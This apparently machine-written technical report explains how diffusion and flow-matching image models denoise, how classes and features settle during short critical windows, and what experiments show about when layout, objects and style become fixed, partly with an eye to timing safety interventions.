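# Timing interventions in diffusion models: which steps and layers control what is generated

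## How a diffusion model generates an image, and where one can intervene

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing that noise over a series of steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used families of text-to-image systems, work this way, and the same idea is used to generate video, audio and text. Older generators, such as generative adversarial networks, turn noise into an image in one pass. Lai, Song and colleagues point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) that working gradually makes a diffusion model slow but allows it to be steered while the image is still forming. Steering ranges from rewording the prompt to editing the network's internal state, and its effect depends on both what is changed and when.

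### Removing noise step by step

Training starts from real images. The training program takes a clean image $x_0$, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the mixture as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of image and noise in the mixture, which ranges from almost pure noise when $\alpha_t$ is near 0 to an almost clean image when it is near 1. The network receives the mixture and a label $t$ for its noise level, and predicts the added noise $\epsilon$. Its error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. A single network learns to do this for all noise levels.

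To generate an image, a sampler (the program that calls the network over and over) draws pure noise and works towards cleaner and cleaner mixtures. Each denoising step takes one pass of the model. In the sampler that Song, Meng and Ermon proposed, called DDIM, a step has two halves. First the network predicts the noise. The mixing formula then has only one unknown left, so the sampler can solve it for the image:

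$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

At each step, the model produces a predicted clean image, which is its estimate of the finished image. The sampler then mixes this estimate with the predicted noise in the proportions for the next, slightly lower noise level, and passes the mixture back to the network.

For example, a pixel might have the value 1.0 at a level where the two square roots are 0.6 (image) and 0.8 (noise). If the network predicts noise of 0.95, the predicted clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.95) / 0.6 = 0.4. If the square roots at the next level are 0.8 and 0.6, the pixel becomes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.89, and the loop repeats.

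Early diffusion models ran through every noise level they had trained on, often a thousand. Song and colleagues showed that their sampler, DDIM, can skip most of these levels without retraining the model, and got high-quality images 10 to 50 times faster. Samplers now usually take between 1 and 50 steps. DDIM also adds no fresh randomness along the way, so the starting noise determines the image. A researcher can therefore rerun the same noise with one thing changed and attribute any difference in the image to that change.

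The predicted clean image takes very little compute, and many safety methods rely on it. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict an average. At the start of generation, a huge number of different images are compatible with the noise, so the early prediction is a blur of all of them. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, explicitly treat a detector's score on the predicted clean image as an approximation to its average score over the possible finished images. But if half of those images contain a face and half contain a wall, their average contains a faint face, which the detector won't necessarily score at one half.

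Most current models denoise a compressed version of the image rather than its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder to compress images into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and then ran the whole denoising process on that grid. A decoder turns the result into pixels in a single pass at the end. The "partial image" in such a model is therefore a noisy latent, and anyone who wants to see a predicted clean image midway has to decode it first.

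Flow-matching models are close relatives. Instead of the noise, the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the partial image should move. In rectified flow, the version that Esser, Kulal and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), a straight line joins each training image to its noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - x_0$$

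The predicted clean image is then $x_t - t\,v$. Real sampling paths can still bend, because the network learns the average velocity of all the lines that pass through a point. For the purposes of this report, flow matching differs little from ordinary diffusion. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) shows that training a diffusion model is equivalent to training a flow-matching model with a particular choice of path. Anyone who knows the noise level can convert a noise prediction into a velocity or a clean image and back.

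### U-Nets, transformers and cross-attention

Stable Diffusion 1 and its successor SDXL use a U-Net. Its down blocks shrink the latent to a coarse grid, a middle block works on that grid, and up blocks enlarge it again. Skip connections carry features directly from the down path to the up path, so fine spatial detail doesn't have to pass through the middle block. In the U-Nets that *EMoE* (2025) describes, the middle block works on a grid of 8 by 8 positions, with 1,280 numbers at each.

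The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. At each cross-attention layer, every position in the image computes a query, and every text vector supplies a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives each position the correspondingly weighted mix of values:

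$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. A position where a dog is forming can thus draw heavily on the word "dog" and hardly at all on "beach". The U-Nets in *EMoE* have such layers in the down, middle and up blocks. In Stable Diffusion 1, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the network adds the time label inside the residual blocks, which sit next to the attention layers. The time label lets the same weights behave differently at different noise levels.

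Newer models have largely dropped the U-Net. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token, and sends the whole sequence through a stack of similar blocks that neither shrink nor enlarge it. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image are all built this way, as Liu, Ye and colleagues note in *TIDE* (2026). Some diffusion transformers keep cross-attention, but Stable Diffusion 3 does not. Esser and colleagues put text tokens and image tokens into one sequence and let them attend to each other, so the representation of the prompt changes from block to block. Stable Diffusion 3 therefore has no exact counterpart to the cross-attention layers that some methods edit in a U-Net.

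### Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

A model that simply follows its prompt-conditioned prediction tends to produce vague images that match the prompt loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the prompt (in their experiments, a class label) with an empty one at random some of the time, so that one network learned to predict both with and without it. During sampling the network runs twice per step, and the sampler extrapolates from the prediction without the prompt towards, and past, the prediction with it:

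$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and the weight $w$ is 7.5. The guided prediction is then 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45, far above both.

A negative prompt names something that should be absent from the image, and it replaces the empty prompt in the formula. If the prediction for the negative prompt is 0.6, the guided prediction becomes 0.6 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.15. The sampler now moves away from 0.6 instead of the empty prompt's 0.2, which changes the sign of the result. Using a negative prompt therefore also removes the usual contrast with the empty prompt. The weight multiplies only the difference between the two predictions, so if both are 0.5, the guided prediction is 0.5 whatever the weight.

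Papers define the guidance weight in two ways. The formula above matches the one in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024), where $w = 1$ means no guidance. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{with}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{without}}$, which gives no guidance at $w = 0$. A weight of 7.5 in the first form is therefore 6.5 in the second, and using 7.5 in the second form by mistake would change the example's result from 2.45 to 2.75.

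### Five places to intervene

The simplest thing to change is the prompt, either its wording or the vectors that the text encoder produces. Choi and Yoon describe one safety method, SAFREE, that shifts the prompt's vectors away from a set of unsafe concepts. A user can also change the guidance term by altering its weight, supplying a negative prompt, or adding another correction to the model's prediction, such as one that lowers a nudity detector's score. Another option is to leave the prediction alone and change the partial image directly. Correcting the prediction and changing the partial image differ little, because the sampler's next step turns a corrected prediction into a shifted partial image.

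Other methods edit the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Liu and colleagues do this to make images larger than those a model was trained on. An image 4,096 pixels a side has 16 times as many image tokens as one 1,024 pixels a side but no more text tokens, so the prompt gets a much smaller share of the attention. To compensate, they add the logarithm of 16, about 2.8, to every text token's attention score. They also vary how sharply attention concentrates from one step to the next. Finally, one can change the model's weights. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at drawing a concept, and the change then affects every step unless someone swaps the altered weights in and out during sampling.

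Every intervention has a place, a strength and a time. Its intervention window is the range of steps or noise levels during which it is active. For a static edit to the prompt or the weights, the window is the whole run.

### Which way time runs

Authors count time in opposite directions. Song and colleagues count $t$ down to 0 at the finished image. Esser and colleagues, and Choi and Yoon, also put the image at 0, with the noise at 1. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* and *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) put the noise at 0 and the image at 1. A correction applied "at t = 0.8" therefore comes near the start of generation in one set of papers and near the end in the other. The meaning of $x_0$ also varies. Song and colleagues use it for the finished image, while Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use it for the starting noise.

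It is safer to describe steps by their position in generation. Early means near pure noise and late means near the finished image, whichever way the time variable runs. Progress is the fraction of denoising completed, from 0 to 1.

Neither a step number nor progress gives the noise level, meaning how much noise the partial image still holds. A common measure, $\sigma$, is the size of the noise relative to the clean image: $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ in the first formula of this section, and $t/(1-t)$ in rectified flow with the noise at 1. Samplers space their steps unevenly along this scale. For SDXL, a latent diffusion model with a U-Net three times the size of its predecessors', Kynkäänniemi and colleagues print a 32-step schedule that begins 14.61, 13.41, 12.28 and ends 0.03, 0. Their spacing rule is

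$$\sigma_i = \left(\sigma_{\max}^{1/\rho} + \frac{i}{N-1}\left(\sigma_{\min}^{1/\rho} - \sigma_{\max}^{1/\rho}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ controls how tightly the steps crowd together at low noise. Their appendix lists 80 and 0.002 as the two endpoints, but the printed SDXL values fit 14.61 and 0.03, with $\rho = 3$. The larger range, with $\rho = 7$, fits the levels they report for EDM2, a model trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Filling in the rule for both models gives:

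| Steps completed (of 32) | Progress | Noise level, SDXL | Noise level, EDM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.61 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 9.3 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

On the SDXL schedule, the noise level falls by half by step 8, a quarter of the way through, and by five sixths by the midpoint. EDM2's noise level is more than three times SDXL's after five steps, but nearly the same at the midpoint. The level at a given step also depends on the total number of steps. Five steps into a 16-step SDXL run, it is 5.2, compared with 9.3 in the longer run. A position such as "step 5 of 30" therefore can't be converted to a noise level without knowing the sampler and its schedule. Noise levels can be compared between samplers if both models scale their clean data alike. This condition matters because the same amount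 of noise is twice as large relative to data with half the spread.

Uneven spacing also changes the effect of an intervention of a given strength. Suppose a DDIM sampler follows the SDXL schedule and someone adds the same small correction to the predicted noise at every step. Under the update rule of Song and colleagues, each correction moves the partial image (rescaled so that its clean part keeps a constant size) in proportion to the drop in noise level at that step. The noise level drops by 1.20 in the first step, 0.35 in the seventeenth and 0.03 in the last, so the first correction moves the image 40 times as far as the last, not counting its effect on later steps. Relative to the noise still present, though, the first step is smaller, removing 8% of that noise while the last step removes all of it.

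## Why features are decided in short stretches of denoising

Denoising lowers the noise level gradually, but many features of the finished image settle abruptly. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians with Stable Diffusion 2.1, added noise to them and denoised them again. After 80 steps of added noise, more than 80% of the portraits kept the same gender, as classified by CLIP, a model that matches images to text. After 84 steps, only about half did. A short stretch of denoising in which a feature settles is called a critical window. The theory of these windows starts from much simpler data than portraits.

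### Two clusters

Suppose half of the training data form a round Gaussian cluster centred on a point $\mu$, and the other half form one centred on $-\mu$, each with a spread of 1 in every direction. Theorists usually add noise by the rule

$$x_t = e^{-t}x_0 + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\,\epsilon$$

which is the mixing formula of the previous section with $\alpha_t = e^{-2t}$. The noising time $t$ is 0 for clean data and grows with the noise, so generation runs from large $t$ to small.

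Noising pulls the two centres in to $\pm e^{-t}\mu$ but leaves the spread of each cluster at 1. While the centres are much closer together than that, the clusters overlap, and a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step can still take a partial image to either one. Once the centres are far apart, the choice is over. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a partial image $x_t$ ends in the cluster at $\mu$:

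$$P(+\mid x_t) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2e^{-t}\,\mu\cdot x_t)}$$

The switch happens around $t = \ln\lVert\mu\rVert$, where $e^{-t}\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$. This gives $t = 2.3$ for $\lVert\mu\rVert = 10$ and $t = 4.6$ for $\lVert\mu\rVert = 100$. The noise level $\sigma$ at the switch is close to $\lVert\mu\rVert$, so widely separated clusters split early in generation, when noise is high. The table shows a partial image at the centre of its cluster, with generation running from top to bottom.

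| Noising time | For $\lVert\mu\rVert = 10$ | For $\lVert\mu\rVert = 100$ | Chance of ending in its own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert + 2$ | 4.3 | 6.6 | 51% |
| $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert + 1$ | 3.3 | 5.6 | 57% |
| $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 2.3 | 4.6 | 88% |
| $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert - 1$ | 1.3 | 3.6 | over 99.999% |

The last column is the same for both values of $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Only the position along $\mu$ carries information about the cluster, so extra dimensions don't widen the window, but they can move it. If two kinds of image differ by the same amount in every pixel, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the choice between them happens at higher noise in larger images.

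How short the window looks depends on how time is measured. Each unit of $t$ changes the noise level by a factor of about 2.7, so the noise falls more than sevenfold between the second and fourth rows. On the 32-step SDXL schedule of the previous section, a drop of that size starting after step 5 would take until about step 20. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*. With the rule above, the window keeps a constant width as the dimension $d$ grows. If the noising process instead adds noise without shrinking the image, and time is measured by the noise level, the width grows like $\sqrt{d}$. They don't yet know whether this matters in practice.

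### From two clusters to many

Li and Chen treat real data as a mixture of many groups, such as brown cats, cats of other colours, and dogs. Suppose an image of a brown cat is noised until time $t$ and then denoised with the full model. A little noise gives back a brown cat, while a lot of noise can give any animal. Li and Chen proved that there can be a range of $t$ in between that gives cats of all colours, in roughly their natural proportions.

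The range begins at $T_{\text{lower}}$, when the noise has made brown cats indistinguishable from other cats, and ends at $T_{\text{upper}}$, when cats start to blur into dogs. For round Gaussian clusters, $T_{\text{lower}}$ is roughly the logarithm of the largest distance between a brown-cat cluster and any other cat cluster, and $T_{\text{upper}}$ is roughly the logarithm of the smallest distance between a cat cluster and a dog cluster. "Cat" therefore has its own range if cats lie closer to one another than to anything else.

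The proof assumes that each group has a single peak that falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian, that some smoothness conditions hold, and that the model is perfect and runs in continuous time. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) drops the condition on the shape of the groups. It assumes only that each noising step depends on the current state alone, that all groups undergo the same noising, and that the sampler reverses it exactly. Its theorem also covers language models that write one token at a time.

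They define the window by total variation distance, TV, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let "before" be the larger group (all cats), "after" the smaller group inside it (brown cats), and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. Then:

- $T_{\text{before}}$ is the smallest noising time at which $\text{TV}(\text{after}, \text{before}) \le \varepsilon$ while $\text{TV}(\text{before}, \text{all outside it}) \ge 1-\varepsilon^2$. Brown cats now look like any cats, but cats still don't look like dogs.
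- $T_{\text{after}}$ is the largest noising time at which $\text{TV}(\text{after}, \text{all outside it}) \ge 1-\varepsilon^2$. Brown cats still stand apart from everything else.

Generation enters the critical window at $T_{\text{before}}$ and leaves it at $T_{\text{after}}$. In the two-cluster example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, solving these conditions gives a window from 3.7 to 1.4 for $\lVert\mu\rVert = 10$, and from 6.0 to 3.7 for $\lVert\mu\rVert = 100$. The width is 2.3 in both cases. Li and colleagues' simpler formulas are bounds, and give a width of 4.4.

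The theorem guarantees that, at a suitable noising time, the TV error between the output and the intended group is at most $\varepsilon\,(1+\max(1,W)/\sqrt{2})$, where $W$ is the share of the data outside the group divided by the share inside it. This bound is $1.7\varepsilon$ for a group that makes up half the data and $71\varepsilon$ for one that makes up 1%. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second bound is useless because TV never exceeds 1. The guarantee is thus weakest for rare concepts, which a safeguard may well target. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a window exists or that it is short. Li and colleagues show that separately, for particular kinds of data.

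### Broad classes before narrow ones

A single image can pass through several windows. Li and Chen simulated four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. These form two pairs centered about 15,000 from zero, with each cluster 100 from the center of its pair. By the two-cluster rule, sampling determines the pair at about $t = \ln 15{,}000 = 9.6$ and the cluster within it at about $\ln 100 = 4.6$. The simulation matched this order. As they added more noise to points from one cluster, denoising returned the points first to that cluster alone, then to both clusters in the pair, then to all four.

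Li and Chen extend this to a tree whose root holds all the data and whose branches hold ever narrower groups. If the groups at each level lie further apart than their own subgroups, generation moves from the root to a leaf, and the broad class settles before the sub-class. However, the order depends on distance, which needn't match how people categorise things. In 250 pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1, they found that the background and the size of the car settled before its colour.

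### Speciation

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, reached the same logarithm through statistical physics. They compare the switch to symmetry breaking, in which a system with several equivalent states falls into one of them. At high noise, the force on a partial image doesn't favour either class. As the noise falls, a barrier grows between the classes and soon becomes too high to cross. They call this moment speciation and place it at

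$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S} = 1, \qquad t_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\Lambda$$

where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. In the two-cluster example $\Lambda = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + 1$, so $\lVert\mu\rVert = 10$ gives 2.3 again. The advantage of this formula is that anyone can compute $\Lambda$ from a dataset without knowing where its clusters are. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same criterion to discrete data.

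To test the formula, Biroli and colleagues trained models on pairs of classes, such as pandas and seashores. They paused generation, made two copies of the partial image, and let each continue with its own noise. The chance that both copies ended in the same class rose from one half to one around the predicted time in all five datasets. For pandas and seashores, the predicted time was 0.56 for images 16 pixels a side and 1.25 for images 32 pixels a side. The increase of 0.69 is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4$, as expected from four times as many pixels if the difference between the classes is spread evenly over them.

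The formula assumes two classes that differ along one dominant direction. A model trained on a thousand classes or on web captions has no single $\Lambda$ that separates a named concept from everything else.

### Why coarse structure usually comes first

Another explanation does not involve clusters. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the frame to fine ones a few pixels wide. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the strength of these patterns in images falls as a power of their frequency, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Increasing noise therefore hides fine patterns first and broad ones last. If strength is inversely proportional to frequency, a pattern ten times as fine disappears under a tenth as much noise, and during generation it reappears only when the noise has fallen to that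 level.

The frequency account and the cluster account both depend on the size of a difference relative to the size of the noise. But a power law is smooth, so frequency alone predicts that the picture sharpens steadily and doesn't explain why the class changes suddenly.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, found both sharp and gradual changes in one experiment. They added varying amounts of noise to ImageNet photographs, denoised them with a model that takes no class label, and used an image classifier's activations to compare each result with its original. Activations in the classifier's last layer, which reflects the class, changed sharply when the noise reached about half of the model's 1,000 steps, while those in its early layers, which respond to local detail, changed gradually. With more noise than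 that, the early layers matched the original better than the last layer did. For example, one photograph of a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. This conflicts with a strict coarse-to-fine order, because a partly denoised image can contain details that will survive while its class is still undecided.

To explain the sudden change, Sclocchi and colleagues built artificial data with a grammar-like structure. A class expands into $s$ parts, each part into $s$ smaller parts, and so on. Each of the $v$ symbols has $m$ permitted expansions, so a fraction $f = m/v^{s-1}$ of all combinations is valid. If $sf$ is below 1, valid combinations are rare enough that a part corrupted by noise can usually be recovered from its neighbours. The class then survives until the noise reaches a threshold, where it is lost abruptly. With $v = 32$, $s = 2$ and $m = 8$, $sf$ is 0.5 and this transition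 appears. If $sf$ is above 1, errors spread from smaller parts to larger ones, and even slight noise hides the class. They argue that Gaussian clusters can't reproduce the details that survive a change of class, so the two-cluster picture is more useful for predicting when a class settles than for predicting what a late change of class would preserve.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that changes become correlated across the whole image near the class transition. This is consistent with the class being decided for the image as a whole.

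### Tests on trained image models

Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, tested the order of decisions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Khilar paused 320 images at 12 noise levels, restarted each one 12 times with fresh noise, and counted the resulting classes. The choice between vehicle and animal settled at a median noise level of 2.4, and the exact class at 1.1. Noise falls during denoising, so the broader choice came first, which supports the tree picture.

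Khilar also tried a measure that takes less computation, the noise level at which a classifier's scores for two classes split into two groups. A Gaussian model built only from each class's average image and pixel covariance predicted these levels with a correlation of 0.89. Simple distances between classes therefore account for most of the order in which pairs split, but not for the timing, since rescaling the classifier's scores alone moved the splits by a median factor of 4.5. The network also affects the timing. An older model, DDPM, committed to a class at noise levels about 20% lower than its training data implied, even after Khilar adjusted for the classes it generates too often.

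Handke and colleagues used the model's own predictions to measure how uncertain the class or prompt remains at each noise level. In a model trained on ImageNet, most classes settled around a common noise range, but "tiger shark" settled at higher noise than "paintbrush". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compared the prompt "a wooden chair" with versions that added one attribute. Blue walls settled early, and a cat or a window settled later. This seems to conflict with Li and Chen's finding that a car's colour settled late. The difference is probably due to area, since distance depends on how many pixels change and by how much, and blue walls change more of the picture than a car's colour does. The result is tentative because adding a few words to a prompt can change more of the image than intended.

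*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how a window affects control, in which a diffusion transformer, DiT-XL, received its class label during only part of generation. The model produced a recognisable golden retriever when the label was present from 30% to 80% of the way through its time scale, counted from noise, and a much worse image when the label was present everywhere except that stretch. When the labelled stretch was shortened to a tenth of the time scale, errors were lowest with the stretch about halfway through, but they were high wherever it was placed, so a tenth was too short to convey the class reliably.

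In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the window was much closer to the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models have earlier windows, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the two models also assign noise levels to their time scales differently. In DiT-XL, the label changed the model's prediction most at about 80% of the way through, long after it had the most influence on the class. A large difference between the predictions with and without a prompt is therefore not enough by itself to locate the window.

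### Pushing before, inside and after the window

The two-cluster example shows what timing does to an intervention. Take a partial image at the centre of the wrong cluster and push it towards the right one by 1, the spread of a cluster. The formula for $P(+\mid x_t)$ then gives its chance of ending in the right cluster:

| When the push comes | Without the push | With the push |
|---|---|---|
| Before the window, at $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert + 2$ | 49% | 56% |
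| Inside it, at $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 12% | 50% |
| After it, at $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert - 1$ | below 0.001% | 0.009% |

The noise still to come largely erases the effect of a push made before the window. The same push made inside the window changes many outcomes. After the window, the gap between possible outcomes keeps growing, and a push strong enough to move the image across it may damage the picture.

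The first row depends on the sampler adding fresh noise. A deterministic sampler such as DDIM adds none, so no later noise erases an early push. In the two-cluster case, an image stays on the side of the midpoint where it started. The same push moves about 68% of the images headed for the wrong cluster into the right one if it comes at the start, 48% at $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert$ and 4% one unit later. For such samplers, the theory gives a good reason not to act late but a much weaker reason to wait until the window opens.

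Most interventions also act at many steps, and their effects accumulate. On an artificial problem with six classes, Khilar applied a correction to the class proportions only at noise levels above 1 and got 79% of the full effect. Applying it only below 1 gave 43%. A correction applied over many steps can therefore still work if it misses part of a window, though its effect is weaker.

None of these results gives the window for a named concept, such as nudity or a particular artist's style, in a particular trained model. The formulas require the distances between images with and without the concept in the model's own distribution, and nobody knows those distances. Some concepts also don't form separate groups. Li and Chen give the example of an orange car, which should turn red or yellow under less noise than it takes to turn purple, and their theorems don't cover such gradual features. Handke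 and colleagues also found that applying guidance throughout generation moves the decisions to higher noise. Researchers therefore have to find the window for a given concept, model and sampler by experiment.

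## Measuring when layout, objects, style and detail are fixed

To find when layout, objects, style and detail are fixed, researchers have switched the prompt partway through generation, edited the network's activations during one stage at a time, and decoded the predicted clean image at every step. All three methods indicate that layout is fixed early and fine detail later. Their results for style differ, largely because they measure different things.

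### Switching the prompt partway

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) start generating an image with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step they switch to a prompt that adds a concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person", and let the model finish. They then ask a vision-language model, Qwen-VL-3B, a yes-or-no question about the image, in this case whether the person is old. They do this from 100 starting noises to get a success rate for that step, and repeat it for every step to plot success rate against switching step. A concept is locked in once switching prompts no longer adds it to the image.

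The method needs images that would otherwise lack the concept, but a prompt for a landscape often produces mountains even if it doesn't mention them. Görgün and colleagues therefore discard starting noises that produce the concept without being prompted for it. If too few remain, they also use the concept as a negative prompt before the switch. This pushes the partial image away from the concept, so some concepts may appear to be fixed earlier than they would be in ordinary generation.

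They tested about 800 combinations of a concept and a setting on five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, the diffusion transformer PixArt-alpha, and two rectified-flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Style, time of day, weather, season and colour became fixed first, over a short stretch. Age and gender came in the middle, with ethnicity somewhat later in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Accessories were the last human attribute to become fixed. The curves barely changed when they used three other vision-language models or reworded the base prompt, though they ran these checks on only a few categories.

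For accessories, success fell through 70% and 50% at these points, converted here to progress:

| Model | Success falls to 70% | Success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| SDXL | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, accessories are the most flexible human attribute, while success for physical traits has already fallen to 50% at progress 0.31. Görgün and colleagues found that, across categories, concepts become fixed earlier and more abruptly in the rectified-flow models than in the other three.

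Some of that difference may come from the time scale, because Görgün and colleagues compared models by normalised timestep rather than by noise level. A rectified-flow sampler with evenly spaced steps reaches a noise level of 1.5 at progress 0.40, while SDXL reaches it at 0.59 on the 32-step schedule described earlier. A feature that settled at the same noise level in both models would therefore seem to settle much earlier in the rectified-flow model. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, because Görgün and colleagues kept each model's released sampler settings, which may not match either schedule.

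How late a concept can be added depends on the setting as well as the concept. In SDXL, a cat can be added to a living room later than a horse can. A baby can be added later to a playground than to a bus stop, while the reverse is true of a teenager. Medical scrubs have to be added earlier on a street than in a hospital. In general, concepts that are unusual for their setting have to be added early. This fits the distance account of critical windows if a living room with a horse differs more from an ordinary living room than one with a cat does. It also means that a single number for "animals" or "clothing" leaves out a lot of variation.

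Adding two concepts at once, such as "coat" and "snowy", usually had little effect on how late each could be inserted. But "female" and "sketch" could each be inserted later when the new prompt contained both.

Görgün and colleagues also ran the test in reverse on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, starting with the concept in the prompt and dropping it partway. Removal stopped working much earlier than insertion did, though the point varied between concepts. They attribute this to the early steps priming the model towards the concept. Another likely reason is that the replacement prompt only omits the concept. A half-formed pair of glasses is compatible with "a photo of a person", so nothing in that prompt steers the model away from them. The paper treats removal as a secondary measure because the results were less stable, but removal is closer to what a safeguard has to do.

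#### Using the curves to edit images

Görgün and colleagues also used the success curves to choose when to switch the prompt to edit an image. They tested this on 88 pairs of prompts with 20 starting noises each, giving 1,760 edited images. They picked the switching step from the average curve for the concept's category, so "switch at 50%" means switching at the step where insertion succeeds half the time. They compared the results with NTI+P2P, which edits an image through its cross-attention maps, and with Stable Flow, another editing method that needs no training. All three scores in the table use CLIP, and higher is better.

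| Method | Similarity to the original image | Match to the new prompt | Match to the intended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at 30% | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Switch at 50% | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| Switch at 60% | 0.863 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| Switch at 70% | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| Switch at 90% | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |

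Switching earlier makes insertion succeed more often, but it also makes the edit stronger and preserves less of the original. Görgün and colleagues recommend switching between 50% and 70%, though only the 50% setting beats both other methods on all three scores. A user changing a person's age in an otherwise good picture has a reason to switch late, while one who needs the concept to appear, whatever happens to the rest of the picture, should switch as early as possible.

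### Editing activations one stage at a time

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) worked with activations inside the network instead of changing the prompt. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps and recorded activations at the first, middle and last steps. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these activations. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. Each autoencoder represented the 1,280 numbers at one image position using at most 10 or 20 of 5,120 possible features.

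To find out what the features meant, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and ran software on the images to outline and name the objects. If a feature's active area overlapped an object's outline closely enough, the feature got that object's name. They could then use where the features were active in a new generation to predict the position of each object in the prompt.

They scored these predictions by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and actual regions divided by the area they cover together. Over 5,000 new prompts, predictions from the network's middle block at the first step scored about 0.26. For two regions of equal size, about 41% of each would lie inside the other. This is a rough prediction, and what the score means depends on the object's size, since guessing that an object fills the whole frame scores 0.26 if the object covers 26% of it. Still,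 the predicted clean image shows nothing recognisable at this point, so the activations hold layout information that isn't yet visible. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle step, partly because the automatic outlines were imperfect.

Tinaz and colleagues then edited the middle block during one of three stages: early (progress 0 to 0.4), middle (0.4 to 0.8) or final (0.8 to 1). To move an object, they added its features in one quarter of the image and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten objects and all four quarters, and counted a success if the object's centre landed in the chosen quarter. To change style, they added one feature across the whole image, which stood for cartoons, paintings, or sea and sand, though the last is closer to scenery than to style. They tested the style edits on 1,000 prompts and counted a success if the edit raised the image's CLIP similarity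 to the feature's words by any amount.

| Stage of edit | Object in chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Style similarity rose | Average rise | Change to the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

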